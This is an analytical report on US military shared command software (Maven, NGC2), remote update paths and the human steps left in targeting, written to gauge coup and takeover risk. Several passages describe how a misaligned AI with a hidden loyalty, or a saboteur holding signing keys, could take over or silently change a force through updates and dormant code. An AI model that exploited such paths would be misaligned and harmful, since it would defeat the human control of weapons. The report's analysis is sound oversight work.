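The second column shows the case where one headquarters can now send assignments to all 600, ten times as many as before, with no new terminals. The automated figure is still low, but it would rise quickly if the force replaced crewed aircraft with drones of the same type.

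Much of the data for such a calculation already exists. Engineers who test data links keep documents listing the messages each platform can send and receive. Slot plans show who can transmit assignments and to whom. Message logs from an exercise would show how many assignments controllers sent, how many a program had drafted, and how often pilots answered that they could not comply. That last number would be especially useful for drones. If an operator is supposed to approve each assignment but has rejected none of 5,000, an investigator should ask whether the operator reads them.

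## How widely do the armed services share one software layer?

Officers in headquarters increasingly read and send data-link messages through a shared software layer that draws on many links and databases at once. The most widespread American example is Palantir's Maven Smart System, which every combatant command uses. Officials have said roughly how many people use Maven, but not how many launchers, ships and aircraft would act on an order sent through it.

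### From separate feeds to one map

A layer of this kind has five parts. Data feeds bring in a drone's video, a satellite image, an intercepted radio call and the fuel state of nearby aircraft, each in its own format. A common data model turns these into objects that every program describes in the same way, so the drone's "vehicle 12" and the satellite's "possible launcher" become one object, the truck on the coast road, with a position, a time and a list of the sensors that saw it. Applications use these objects, for example to draw them on a map or manage the list of targets. AI models find objects in video, summarise reports or propose what to do. Finally, outgoing connections pass the results to other systems, such as an ally's database or the computer that controls a rocket launcher.

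The common data model needs only one translator per system, while connecting n systems directly to one another could take up to n(n − 1)/2. Central Command's version of Maven drew on 179 data sources in 2024, according to CSIS, so engineers needed roughly 179 translators, when direct connections might have required 15,931. But a mistake in the shared data, such as recording a truck and a passing bus as one vehicle, shows up in every application.

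The 179 sources all supply incoming data. A program that can read a launcher's status can order it to fire only if the launcher's own system also accepts the program's messages. DefenseScoop reports that budget documents for 2027 describe Maven as combining "thousands of discrete data streams", but these streams are also incoming. Neither the Pentagon nor Palantir has published the number of outgoing connections that can carry an order.

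Maven's parts include Foundry, Palantir's general data platform, and an application called Target Workbench, according to the U.S. Marine Corps' *ANNOUNCEMENT OF MAVEN SMART SYSTEM LICENSING FOR MARINE CORPS* (2025). CSIS also read unpublished Palantir documents that describe tools based on large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. Maven Agent Studio offers interactive assistants that can access an organisation's own information. Maven Logic lets people who don't write code build and release functions that run on language models. A headquarters might use a tool like this to automate one of its own steps without buying anything, and no budget line or contract would record the change.

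DefenseScoop's *DOD components face ‘aggressive’ timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026) reports that Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said in a public demonstration in March 2026 that Maven did in one system what had taken "eight or nine". At a later conference he said "six, eight, ten", according to Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*. The number presumably varies because headquarters started with different collections of software. In many cases Maven has replaced the screens that analysts look at, while the sensors and databases behind them still feed it.

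Stanley (2026), in *Written Statement for the Record*, told Congress that European Command was turning Maven into a command-and-control system to replace its older common picture of operations. According to the U.S. Army's *Army's Combined Arms Command to integrate Maven C2 smart system into training*, Maven automates tasks that soldiers used to do with older command-post software. A headquarters depends on the new system once it has retired the old one and its staff have forgotten how to use it.

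### How many people use Maven?

In September 2024, a five-year contract worth up to $99.8 million opened Maven to all the military services, according to Intelligence Community News' *Palantir expands Maven Smart System*. The figures published since then are not fully consistent. The January and September figures below come from James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official whom Harper quotes.

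| Date | Users | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Over 20,000 | Reported total, cited by CSIS |
| January 2026 | About 50,000 | Mazol, speaking in September |
| May 2026 | "Over 50 thousand" | Stanley's testimony |
| About May 2026 | Roughly 80,000 | Extrapolation by CSIS |
| September 2026 | Over 100,000 | Mazol |

CSIS started from the 20,000 and applied Palantir's claim that the number of users doubles every six months, which gives 80,000 after a year. At that rate, there would be about 50,000 users in January 2026, which matches Mazol's figure, and about 127,000 in September, somewhat more than the reported "over 100,000". Growth may have slowed a little, or the reported figure may be a loose description of a larger number.

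The figure in Stanley's testimony, just over 50,000 users, doesn't fit the others. If Maven had 50,000 users in January and kept growing, it should have had many more by May, after more than two months of war with Iran. Stanley's office may have used an old number as a safe minimum, or counted only people who had logged in recently. Stanley also reported a fourfold increase in users but gave no starting date. If that increase began with the war, Maven had only about 13,000 users when the war started, fewer than in May 2025. The fourfold increase may therefore refer to Central Command alone, or to a longer period.

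Despite these discrepancies, the overall trend is rapid growth. But a "user" could be anyone from a targeting officer who works in Maven all day to a clerk who opened an account and never returned. Saying that every combatant command uses Maven is just as vague. A Transportation Command spokesperson told DefenseScoop that Maven was one of several tools it used, which suggests that it depends on Maven less than European Command does.

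### The Marine Corps and the Coast Guard

The Marine Corps has published a rarer kind of figure, the number of people who actually used Maven. About 5,500 Marines used it in the month before a training summit in August 2026, according to *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026). That is about 3% of an active-duty force of roughly 170,000.

The Marine Corps has greatly widened its access to Maven Smart System. The licence it bought in August 2025 covered a long list of commands, but only on the Pentagon's secret-level network. Since 1 October 2026, every Marine command, including the reserves, has been able to open accounts on any network its members may use. A source quoted in *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access* (Vincent, 2026) said this would cover the unclassified, secret and top secret versions.

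The 3% also understates how far Maven has spread between units. Since 7 July, all Marine units have had to report their operations through ODIN, an application inside Maven, according to C4ISRNET's *Marines expand use of Maven with new AI operational reporting tool* (2026). A battalion of 800 people may need only one or two of them to file its reports, so a few thousand users could represent the entire service. ODIN sends information upwards and gives no unit a new source of orders. But it makes every Marine unit depend on Maven for part of its daily work, and commanders who already receive all their reports through one system have an obvious reason to reply through it.

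The Coast Guard, a military service within the Department of Homeland Security, published a plan in November 2026 that includes Maven. Harper (2026) reports in *Coast Guard’s updated Force Design plan includes Maven Smart System* that the plan refers to giving front-line operators "decentralized autonomy". The service is also developing a separate network, Coastal Sentinel, which will connect its existing sensors and include its own tasking tools. Work on the first phase should begin in San Diego in fiscal 2027. The Coast Guard might therefore use Maven mainly to see what other forces are doing, while sending its own orders through Coastal Sentinel.

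Mazol said the Pentagon was also extending Maven to the National Guard Bureau. The Coast Guard and National Guard do much of their work inside the United States, so a system that could task them would help someone planning a coup more than one that could task bombers on Guam. The evidence so far shows only access to Maven and plans for access, not that Maven can task either force.

### The Army's separate layer

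The Army teaches its officers to use Maven, but it is also buying Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2), its own network and software for divisions and corps. NGC2 has four parts. The lower two are transport (radios and satellite links) and infrastructure (servers and other computers). Above them are a data layer, which holds information in a common form, and the applications that soldiers use. Here, a unit counts as sharing software with other units only if it has at least the data layer.

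Headlines about fielding can hide this difference. In September 2026, III Armored Corps in Texas became the first unit to exchange its older network for NGC2 equipment under the Army's new fielding process. It received only transport and infrastructure, according to *III Armored Corps receiving baseline NGC2 capabilities* (Lawrence, 2026). I Corps, which focuses on the Pacific, was to receive all four parts, starting with software in October. Both would be equal in a count of corps with NGC2, though III Armored Corps had only the foundations for sharing data and orders.

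Anduril and Lockheed Martin built rival versions of NGC2 until June 2026, when the Army chose Anduril, whose Lattice software now provides the common data layer. By then, two divisions had experimented with NGC2 for more than a year. Williams (2026) reports in *Army aims to sync two divisions using next-gen C2 by year's end* that the Army aimed to synchronise the two divisions on the system by the end of that year.

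In October Anduril announced a contract worth up to $1.8 billion over five years to expand the system. Lawrence (2026) reports in *Army awards Anduril contract worth up to $1.8B over five years* that the base period, which covers I Corps, is worth $162.8 million, or about 9% of the maximum. The contract is good evidence of what the Army intends, but $1.8 billion is a ceiling, and the Army could spend much less.

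I Corps commands four divisions. If each division could task only its own units through NGC2, the widest reach would be one division, but it would be all four if the corps headquarters could task any unit directly. Both arrangements could use the same software and cost the same, because they differ only in who has permission to task which units.

When the Army tested NGC2 in the Mojave Desert in July, soldiers there were also working with new drones that were not connected to it. Drones are among the easier machines to task automatically, so when a division is said to have NGC2, analysts should ask separately whether its drones are connected.

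### Which layers carry orders?

CSIS describes Maven as a system that lets users select a target, compare available weapons and order a strike. A former senior defence official quoted in *Feinberg’s new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’ for CJADC2* (2026) was less sure what Maven would become. The official told DefenseScoop that using it for command and control would be "fundamentally different" from using it to share information, and that moving targeting decisions onto it would be "a big deal".

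These accounts are compatible if the order goes to another person first. When a user in a headquarters clicks on a strike option, the message may go to a duty officer elsewhere, who checks it and passes it on by radio or data link. Maven then saves time, but the officer can still refuse. If the message instead goes straight to a launcher's fire-control computer, Maven has a direct technical link to the launcher. The published descriptions do not establish which arrangement is usual.

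The War Data Platform is easier to classify, because nothing in Stanley's description suggests that it sends orders. Its tasking reach therefore appears to be zero. The Pentagon is creating it by splitting Advana, its large data system, in two. Financial management and audits stay on Advana, while the new platform supplies data to people who fight wars or gather intelligence. Stanley calls it their "single source of truth". In a crisis, a false entry could still cause harm by misleading every headquarters that trusted it.

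The distinction between data and orders is less clear in the Joint Fires Network. Blumenstein writes in *C3BM takes lead on Joint Fires Network* that the network brings fires tasks into a common data layer of objects. In such software, a task can be a database object, much like a track. Whether it works as an order depends on who has permission to create it and whether a ship or battery treats it as binding. An administrator could change either without installing another radio.

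The network operates within special access programmes, the Pentagon's category for unusually restricted secrets, according to a budget summary on the contracting website HigherGov. This makes the network harder to merge with a system that more than 100,000 people use, though a narrow connection would still be possible.

The Air Force has its own effort, the DAF Battle Network, which Blumenstein says integrates roughly 50 formal programmes. In the U.S. Air Force's *DAF BATTLE NETWORK ‘as lethal as ever,’ says C3BM leader*, an officer describes an experiment in which AI services proposed weapons for a target and only some of the proposals were viable. A person still has to choose the weapon. The Navy has said too little publicly about Project Overmatch for outsiders to tell how it handles orders.

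| Layer | Main purpose | Public evidence on orders |
|---|---|---|
| Maven | Combine data, manage targets, plan | A user can order a strike, but who receives the order is unclear |
| NGC2 | Connect Army divisions and corps | Target data has passed through it to a Marine launcher |
| Joint Fires Network | Plan and carry out attacks across services | It handles fires tasks, but its reach is unknown |
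| War Data Platform | Supply data to users and applications | None |
| DAF Battle Network | Connect Air Force and Space Force programmes | AI services recommend weapons in experiments |
| Project Overmatch | Connect naval forces | Too little published to judge |

The layers can also work together. In a March 2026 exercise, an Army special forces group sent target data from a commercial network through the 4th Infantry Division's NGC2 systems to a Marine Corps weapon. The Marines used Maven for their common picture in that exercise. According to the U.S. Marine Corps' *Closing the Sensor-to-Shooter Gap, One Dynamis Serial at a Time* (2026), the data crossed three networks with human oversight but less typing than usual. Sharing rocket flight paths digitally also cut the time needed to clear airspace by up to 80%.

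This is the best public evidence that a target can pass from one service's software to another service's weapon. But it comes from the organisation that ran the exercise, and engineers were rewriting code during it. The account omits which system issued the order to fire, who approved it, and whether the same route would work later with a different launcher.

### What remains outside, including nuclear command

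The Pentagon's budget documents describe its joint command software as "fragmented deployments" that it wants to turn into a single set of tools. One gap is units with poor connections, and the 2027 budget requests $60 million for a browser-based command centre that they could use alongside Maven. Stanley told Congress that his office was also installing Maven-linked nodes with forward units in the Middle East, and that four more were on the way. He said the nodes were meant to supply headquarters with tactical data. This would improve what commanders see before it changed what they could order.

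Nuclear weapons are outside the shared software layer for a different reason. The United States commands them through a dedicated system of warning sensors, protected communications, authentication codes and trained crews, and only the President can authorise their use. Strategic Command, which is responsible for these forces, uses Maven, as all the combatant commands do. Defense One describes that use as analysis of intelligence and operational data, which is not evidence that a nuclear order could pass through Maven. When DefenseScoop asked the commands about Maven, Strategic Command referred the questions to the Pentagon, which declined to comment, so outsiders cannot check exactly how separate Maven is from nuclear command.

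The boundary is strong for orders but weaker for information. Some warning satellites support both nuclear forces and ordinary missile defence, and a B-52 bomber can carry either nuclear or conventional missiles. Maven could in principle help task such a bomber for a conventional strike, but a nuclear order would still have to arrive by the separate route. Stanley told Congress that Maven serves decision-makers up to the President, so false information in Maven might influence a nuclear decision even if the software could not transmit one. The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review promised to keep a person "in the loop" for actions critical to such decisions, but that person would still need accurate information.

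The separation of nuclear command is only a small obstacle to a coup, since missiles in silos are of little use for holding a capital. This separation matters more if a foreign attacker or a misaligned AI system captures the shared software layer. The attacker would not gain the nuclear arsenal along with the conventional forces, and the government could still retaliate with nuclear weapons because their command does not depend on the captured software.

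### Depending on one supplier

The ceiling on Palantir's main Maven contract was $480 million in May 2024 and, a year later, nearly $1.3 billion. A Marine Corps message that Vincent quotes calls Maven "government-owned" and "contractor-operated", and says that its data and interfaces belong to the Defense Department. But Stanley has called it Palantir's "software-as-a-service product", and told a conference that he would rather pay for a licence than own software. Most likely, the government owns what it has put into Maven but not the commercial code underneath. If so, it could take its data to another company, avoiding one of the problems GAO found with proprietary interfaces, but the new company would have to rebuild the applications and thousands of staff would have to learn them.

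The former official who spoke to DefenseScoop thought making Maven the "platform of platforms" would lock the Pentagon in for a decade. Outside companies can build applications on Maven, which gives users more choice but also means more would stop working if Palantir's platform failed or the Pentagon tried to leave it.

When Anduril announced its contract, it said that no company should control every element of the Army's command-and-control software, and other suppliers do have a share. A company called Air won an NGC2 contract worth up to $200 million for readiness software, according to Edwards (2026), in *Air Books $200M DOW Contract for Army NGC2*. But if 20 companies write applications that all read and write through Lattice, the Army still depends on one supplier for the layer those applications share.

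Palantir and Anduril are different companies, which gives the American forces some protection against a single hidden loyalty or flaw, but their work overlaps. Palantir was on the team Anduril led when the Army began prototyping NGC2 in 2025. Anduril is also developing the Edge Data Mesh, which the Pentagon has considered combining with Maven.

Outsiders also can't tell who is in charge of Maven inside the government. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office recently became the Super Intelligence Office, after a presidential order in September required agencies to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". In late November its website named only two leaders. Vincent (2026), in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, reports that an unnamed source said Colonel Molly Solsbury no longer directed the Maven programme,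 and that spokespeople would not say who did. Congress may well know, but an analyst judging common control needs to know who can approve changes to the platform, and this has become harder to find out as the platform has spread.

### Better figures than a user count

The number of users doesn't measure how dangerous military software is. GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's general portal for AI tools, had 1.2 million users in May 2026, more than 20 times the figure for Maven in the same testimony. But staff use it for tasks such as searching the law, and nothing in the testimony suggests that it can send an order to a launcher.

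A system can also have fewer users because each one can do more. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, a targeting cell of about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of one that had more than 2,000 staff during the Iraq war, according to an assessment that CSIS quotes. If other headquarters achieved anything similar, Maven could lose users while handling a growing share of the force's orders.

Three other figures would be more useful: the share of shooters that each layer can task, the number of independent layers, and the dependence on the largest supplier. Two layers are independent if neither can send orders through the other and no supplier, credential or update path controls both. To measure dependence, an analyst can calculate each supplier's share of the shooters that the layers can task, then divide one by the sum of the squared shares. The result is the effective number of suppliers,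 which is 3 if three suppliers have equal shares and 1 if a single supplier has everything.

Suppose a country has 1,000 shooters. Layer A can task 500 of them, layer B 300 and layer C 200, with no overlap, and a different company supplies each layer. The table shows three successive changes.

| Stage | Users | Widest tasking reach | Independent layers | Largest supplier's share | Effective suppliers |
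|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three separate layers | 40,000 | 50% | 3 | 50% | 2.6 |
| All three issue more accounts | 80,000 | 50% | 3 | 50% | 2.6 |
| A can send orders through B | 80,000 | 80% | 2 | 50% | 2.6 |
| A's supplier also takes over B | 80,000 | 80% | 2 | 80% | 1.5 |

The user count doubles when nothing important has changed, then stays the same while a plotter's chances improve. Connecting A and B raises the number of shooters that one system can task from 500 to 800. The new contract doesn't change that number, but it means that one company's engineers could compromise the software behind 80% of the force.

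Outsiders can fill in only the first column for the United States, and even the official figures for that column conflict. The Pentagon could calculate the rest from its lists of interfaces, permissions and contracts. It would also need to check which services the main suppliers rely on, because layers from three companies may run on the same cloud service or use the same language model. Maven at first relied on a single company's language models, and the Pentagon's technology chief said in 2026 that the department would never again be "single-threaded" on one company.

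## How quickly can software be changed remotely across a force?

A supplier still has influence after a force adopts its software, because somebody has to keep changing it. Engineers repair faults, close security holes and replace one AI model with another, increasingly through remote "over-the-air" updates. To measure how much of a force one organisation controls, an analyst therefore has to ask who can update the force's machines as well as who can give them orders.

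### One update, from code to activation

Suppose the drone watching the coast road starts to mistake buses for missile trucks in heavy rain. Soldiers of the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps had a milder version of this problem while developing Maven. Probasco (2024), in *Building the Tech Coalition*, a study for Georgetown University, recounts that the soldiers noticed an algorithm getting worse as the weather changed and consulted the developers, who quickly improved it.

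To fix the drone's software, developers retrain its recognition model on pictures taken in the rain and store the new model in a shared repository. A build program turns it into a package that the drone's computer can run. Testers try the package on recorded video, then in a simulator, and perhaps on a few real drones. They look for new faults as well as the old one, since a model that no longer mistakes buses for trucks may have begun to miss trucks.

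An official then has to approve the change. Pentagon software needs an "authority to operate", a formal decision to accept its security risks, before it may run on a network. Defense One (2026) reports that Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, called such authorisations a bottleneck and said the full process, from asking companies for proposals to authorising operation, "could be 18 months". Updates to approved software can move faster if officials review only what has changed.

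Next, someone signs the package digitally. A program calculates a short fingerprint of the package and uses a secret key to produce a signature from it. The drone holds the matching public key and uses it to check that the holder of the secret key signed the package and that nobody has altered it since. The check cannot detect a bad package that the right person signed, and anyone who steals the secret key can make any package pass.

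Servers send the signed package to the drones by radio or satellite, although a person may have to carry it on a disk to an isolated network. Each drone installs the package, often beside the old version, and activates it at the next restart. Engineers can also install new code and leave it switched off until they change a setting weeks later. This lets a whole fleet change over on the same day, but a new behaviour can also be present in every machine before anyone has seen it.

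### Control without orders

Whoever writes a software update can change how machines respond to orders to attack or move, without giving any such order. Suppose the coastal force's headquarters can send a firing order to all 100 launchers, but each battery commander must confirm it. Headquarters then has a tasking reach of 100% and an automated tasking reach of 0%. If an engineer sends out an update that deletes the confirmation step, automated tasking reach rises to 100% without any new radio link or change to headquarters' permissions. Other updates could make the launchers accept orders from a new sender, ignore their usual one, or do nothing for a day. A day of inaction might be enough for a plotter with a loyal minority.

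An engineer outside the chain of command, such as a contractor's employee, has no authority to order a launcher to move. But with the signing key and access to the distribution servers, that engineer could change how all 100 launchers behave. Because an update can change this behavior, any measurement of tasking reach is valid only until the next update.

A supplier can also gain influence by withholding updates. In March 2025, politicians in several European countries asked whether the United States could remotely disable their F-35s. The American office that runs the programme replied that the aircraft has no "kill switch". But most foreign operators depend on the United States for new software and the mission data files that help an F-35 recognise enemy radars. An aircraft that stopped receiving them would still fly, but it would become less useful as enemies changed their equipment.

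### Four measures of an update path

Four figures describe how much control a path gives and how quickly someone could use it:

- Installation time is the time from approval until a stated share of the fleet, such as 90%, is running the new version.
- Remote share is the percentage of platforms that an organisation can update without physical access.
- Independent approvals are the people or organisations that must each agree before an update goes out. Two of them count as one if the same superior or credential can supply both.
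- Reversal time is how long it takes to restore the previous version across the fleet.

The share of updates delivered remotely, the installation time and the number of approvals all depend on which software the analyst is measuring. A ship may receive new planning software by satellite but new missile-control software only in port, so its remote share would be 100% for planning software and 0% for missile-control software. Analysts should measure installation time across all the machines, not just the first, because drones that are switched off in storage will miss the update. They should count approvals along the shortest permitted route, including any emergency procedure, since a plotter would choose that route.

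Approvals can also lose their independence without any change to the paperwork. Stanley said his office was trialling AI to speed up authorisations. If one company's model both wrote and reviewed an update, code serving a hidden loyalty in that model could pass both stages.

A hypothetical fleet of 1,000 drones shows how the measures conflict. The operator can reach 900 of them by network and install an update on any number of those within an hour. It may send the update to all 900 at once, or it may start with ten, wait 24 hours, add 100 more, wait another 24 hours, and then update the remaining 790.

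| | All at once | In stages |
|---|---|---|
| Time for an urgent repair to reach all 900 | 1 hour | 49 hours |
| Drones affected if a fault appears after 3 hours | 900 | 10 |
| Drones affected if a fault appears after 30 hours | 900 | 110 |
| Drones affected if a fault stays hidden for a month | 900 | 900 |

Releasing an update in stages works well against accidental faults, which tend to show up on their own. It works much less well against sabotage, because a saboteur can plant a hidden instruction that stays inactive until every drone has it. A reviewer has to find that instruction in the code or the model before anyone signs the package.

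### Headquarters software, ships, aircraft and drones

The fastest military updates go to software that runs on servers. XVIII Airborne Corps developed its version of Maven in 90-day cycles of building, testing, feedback and release. Probasco says the corps timed these cycles to match its exercises. An unconfirmed figure of 62 updates in ten months would mean an update about every five days. Both figures could be right if most of the 62 were small corrections between larger releases. Neither includes the number of machines updated, but this matters less for server software because one installation can change what every user of that server sees.

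At least 21 companies, and perhaps as many as 70, helped to build the corps's version. A single contractor, ECS Federal, managed the process of adding, removing and updating all their software.

Equipment outside headquarters often still needs someone nearby to update its software. The U.S. Army's *Adaptive Edge* describes software readiness officers, embedded with every division and corps, who make sure soldiers have the latest patches. A unit that relies on these officers will usually be updated more slowly than a server, but an officer on site is more likely to notice if a patch breaks something.

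The US Navy's modernisation effort Compile to Combat in 24 Hours aimed to get finished code to a ship within a day. It covered applications on a ship's general network. Large upgrades to the Aegis combat system, by contrast, have traditionally taken place during months in port, when engineers may replace computers as well as code. A fast update to a ship's maintenance-records software is therefore poor evidence that anyone ashore could change how the ship fires its missiles.

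Writing and testing the F-35's software has slowed updates more than sending it to the aircraft has. The Pentagon stopped accepting new aircraft in July 2023 because the software for a hardware upgrade, Technology Refresh 3, was not ready. When deliveries resumed a year later, the aircraft came with an interim version suitable for training but not combat. Sending the software over the air would not have shortened the delay much. But once a version is ready, it goes to more than 1,000 aircraft in many countries, so a flaw could spread widely even if ground crews load every copy by hand.

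Autonomy software can change much faster, at least on a test aircraft. Between December 2022 and September 2023, engineers working with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, used AI to fly a modified F-16 called the X-62A, with human pilots aboard who could take over. They changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 test flights. Because this was a single, closely watched aircraft, the tests don't show how quickly an air force could update a fleet.

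For its new uncrewed fighters, the US Air Force has adopted a government-owned standard that separates the autonomy software from the airframe, so it can replace one company's software with another's. The standard should make it easier to remove a bad model and buy from several suppliers. But if every aircraft takes its autonomy software from the same approved store, whoever controls the store can change the behaviour of all of them.

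Small attack drones may not need remote updates. An army that loses most of its drones within weeks can update its fleet's software through the factory, because replacements arrive with the new version. An analyst who counted only radio updates would give such a fleet a remote share of zero, although one manufacturer could replace nearly all the fleet's software in a month or two.

### Replacing Anthropic's models in 2026

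In 2026 the Pentagon set out to remove Claude, Anthropic's language model, from all its networks. Until early that year, Claude was the only large language model publicly known to run on the Pentagon's classified networks, according to Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* Anthropic wanted contract terms that ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, but the Pentagon insisted on using the model for all lawful purposes. On 27 February, Hegseth announced that Anthropic would continue its services for "no more than six months" (Breaking Defense, 2026).

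In a memo of 6 March, the Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, formally ordered commanders to remove Anthropic's products from their systems within 180 days, by 2 September. Contractors had the same deadline for their defence work. CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology* reports that only Davies could grant an exemption, for critical operations that had no alternative. The Star's *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says* (2026) reports that officials were to give priority to systems that support missions such as nuclear weapons and ballistic missile defence. A language model could support such a mission by summarising reports, so their priority does not establish that nuclear orders ever passed through Claude.

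Estimates of the time needed to replace Claude ranged from minutes to more than a year. A source close to Palantir told Scientific American that swapping one model for another was simple, and the magazine put the time in minutes. Disconnecting Claude from everything built around it was harder. One source told Reuters that Palantir would have to rebuild parts of Maven because its prompts and automated workflows relied on Anthropic's coding tool (*Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude*, Air Force Times, 2026). In the same report, Joe Saunders, who heads a government contractor, said certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months.

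Officials were more optimistic in public. In March, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said he was "pretty confident" of meeting the deadline and expected little disruption, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon CTO ‘pretty confident’ about life after Anthropic*. He said OpenAI's models were already in place and Google's would follow. Stanley, who was a little more cautious, said it would take more than a month just to start moving away from the products that forces were using against Iran, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). By 1 May, the Pentagon had agreements with seven firms to put their AI on classified networks, according to DW.

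On 10 September, eight days after the deadline, Michael said that "about 90%" had moved and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that all the Maven and Palantir work had moved "months ago". Michael did not say what the 90% measured, and a percentage of users could differ greatly from a percentage of systems.

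Even so, Maven evidently changed models in less than six months, much faster than Saunders estimated. His estimate was for replacing a whole system, while Palantir kept Maven and replaced only part of it. The new models may also have been far along in the approval process already, or officials may have shortened the usual reviews. A slow approval process offers limited protection if senior leaders can speed it up.

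Staff caused much of the delay. A Pentagon technologist told Reuters that some were "slow-rolling" the change because they were still using Claude to build workflows. The chief information officer of one federal agency planned to do the same and wait for a settlement. Other staff complied but went back to searching large datasets by hand in Excel. Such resistance would be useful against a malicious change only if staff knew about it, and they would not know if someone replaced a model without changing what appeared on screen.

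Users might still notice that a new model answers differently. According to The Star's *Pentagon tests rival AI models in race to replace Anthropic* (2026), selected heavy users in five theatre commands tested models from OpenAI and Google on a separate platform, and the models responded differently to the same prompts. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official, warned in Scientific American that people used to Claude's mistakes might look for those while the new model made others. If a force changes its model everywhere at once, all its staff will face the same unfamiliar errors during the same weeks.

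Kahn also said that Claude was not connected to anything that could launch a weapon. Replacing it therefore changed the information and advice that officers received but did not change how any launcher behaved. If the same model had been part of the fire-control software of 1,000 drones, the memo would have changed how those drones chose and attacked targets.

The Pentagon may yet have to consider reversing the change. A federal judge in San Francisco ruled for Anthropic in the summer, but in September an appeals court in Washington upheld the company's designation as a supply-chain risk by two votes to one. *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision* (Vincent, 2026) reports that 17 former officials asked the full court in October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling threatened every defence contractor. Some contractors had considered removing Claude in a way that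 would let them restore it quickly. Most of the time needed to reverse the change would again go into workflows and approvals, not the model itself.

The appeals court accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. Technically, the argument applies to any supplier that can change a model after delivery, including the companies that replaced Anthropic. A government can reduce this risk by testing each new version and holding the key used to sign updates.

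### Viasat and CrowdStrike

An attack on a civilian satellite network shows how many machines can be affected through a single network. On 24 February 2022, about an hour before Russian troops invaded Ukraine, the attack disabled tens of thousands of modems in Ukraine and other European countries. The American company Viasat owned the network, and Ukraine's armed forces were among its users. In Germany, operators lost their remote connection to about 5,800 wind turbines, which kept turning. The United States, Britain and the European Union blamed Russia for the attack.

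The attackers had gained access to the part of the network that managed the modems, so they could reach customers in many countries without going near them. Modems that no longer worked could not download a fix, so Viasat shipped nearly 30,000 replacements to bring customers back online. The share of modems changed remotely was therefore high in the attack and much lower in the repair.

The other case was an accident. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to computers running Microsoft Windows and withdrew it 78 minutes later. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million machines crashed, or about 109,000 for each minute the update was available. These were less than 1% of all Windows computers, but they included machines at airlines, hospitals, banks and emergency call centres. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights.

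CrowdStrike stopped the update in little more than an hour, which protected computers that had not yet received it. Technicians had to restart or repair many of the others by hand, and it took about ten days for 99% of them to come back online. The time it took to stop the update was therefore a poor guide to how long it would take to reverse its effects.

The faulty file contained data for recognising threats, not a new version of the program. Some customers had delayed new versions as a precaution, but the delay did not cover this kind of file. An armed force could make the same mistake if it required three approvals for new code but only one for a target library, a prompt or a list of authorised senders, any of which can change what a machine does.

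Weapons run more varied software than office computers, and many have no permanent connection to a supplier, so neither case shows that an attacker could disable an army as easily. The Pentagon's plans for shared software and common standards would reduce that protection.

### Repairing faults without spreading them

Slow updates are also dangerous. If engineers discover a vulnerability in a drone's software, an enemy can exploit it until every drone is patched. Six months was tolerable in a dispute over contract terms, but would be far too long to leave a model in use after discovering it had a hidden loyalty. Commanders could switch the model off at once, but only if their staff could work without it.

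Giving each of the ten coastal batteries its own update office and signing keys would limit how many batteries a faulty update or a stolen key could affect. But the force would need ten competent offices, and the weakest might leave a vulnerability unpatched for months. The batteries' software could also diverge until they no longer exchanged tracks properly.

As a compromise, a force could write software fixes centrally and let each battery decide when to install them. The battery could first try an update on one launcher and keep the old version on the rest. Requiring signatures from two organisations with separate staff would protect against a single disloyal engineer. These precautions take time, so the force would want a faster route for emergencies.

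The force could build that route by letting a single official switch a function off, while requiring several approvals to add a function or accept a new sender of orders. The official could then remove a dangerous model quickly, but installing another would take longer. However, the official could use the same switch to help a coup. The force could guard against this by letting each battery commander override the shutdown locally, but some commanders might then keep a compromised model running.

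## How much human action remains between detection and order?

Some systems may have no human confirmation step for a malicious update to delete. To judge how many shooters a program could task by itself, an analyst has to find out what people still do between detecting a target and ordering an attack. Automated air defence has removed most of those human steps for short-range shots at incoming missiles. For strikes on ground targets, the fullest public evidence concerns Maven, which Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, demonstrated on video in March 2026.

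### From a yellow box to a strike

Suppose a drone films the missile truck on the coast road. According to CSIS, one of Maven's computer-vision models finds the truck in the video and puts a yellow box around it, and an analyst checks the label. A few clicks then turn the box into a target. In a demonstration described by DefenseScoop, Stanley gave the sequence as "left click, right click, left click". Maven proposes and ranks weapons that could strike the truck, based on distance, fuel and time. A user picks one, orders the strike and watches the result through the sensors.

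| Step | What software does | What a person does | Missing from public accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Finds and labels objects in video and images | Reviews what the software has flagged | Current error rates |
| Validation | Shows the label beside other data | Confirms or corrects it | Time spent, and share of labels rejected |
| Nomination | Moves the detection into a target workflow | Clicks to start the move | Share of nominations that begin with an AI suggestion |
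| Matching to a weapon | Proposes and ranks options | Chooses one | How often users take the top option |
| Approval | Supplies the information | Decides whether to strike, according to officials | Who approves which targets, and how |
| Sending the order | Transmits it | Clicks to order the strike | Who or what receives it |
| Checking the result | Displays sensor feeds | Judges the damage | How often anyone does so |

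Approval is the hardest step to see, although according to Air Force doctrine it can take the longest. In Stanley's account, a user who has selected a course of action can "move directly" to "actioning" the target. A former senior defence official complained to DefenseScoop that the video was an "extended Palantir commercial" and that viewers wrongly concluded AI was running the war with Iran. A demonstration meant to impress will naturally leave out delays, legal review and disagreements, so it is best treated as evidence of the fewest human actions the software needs. A real headquarters may require many more, but if only its own rules require them, a commander can drop them without changing the software.

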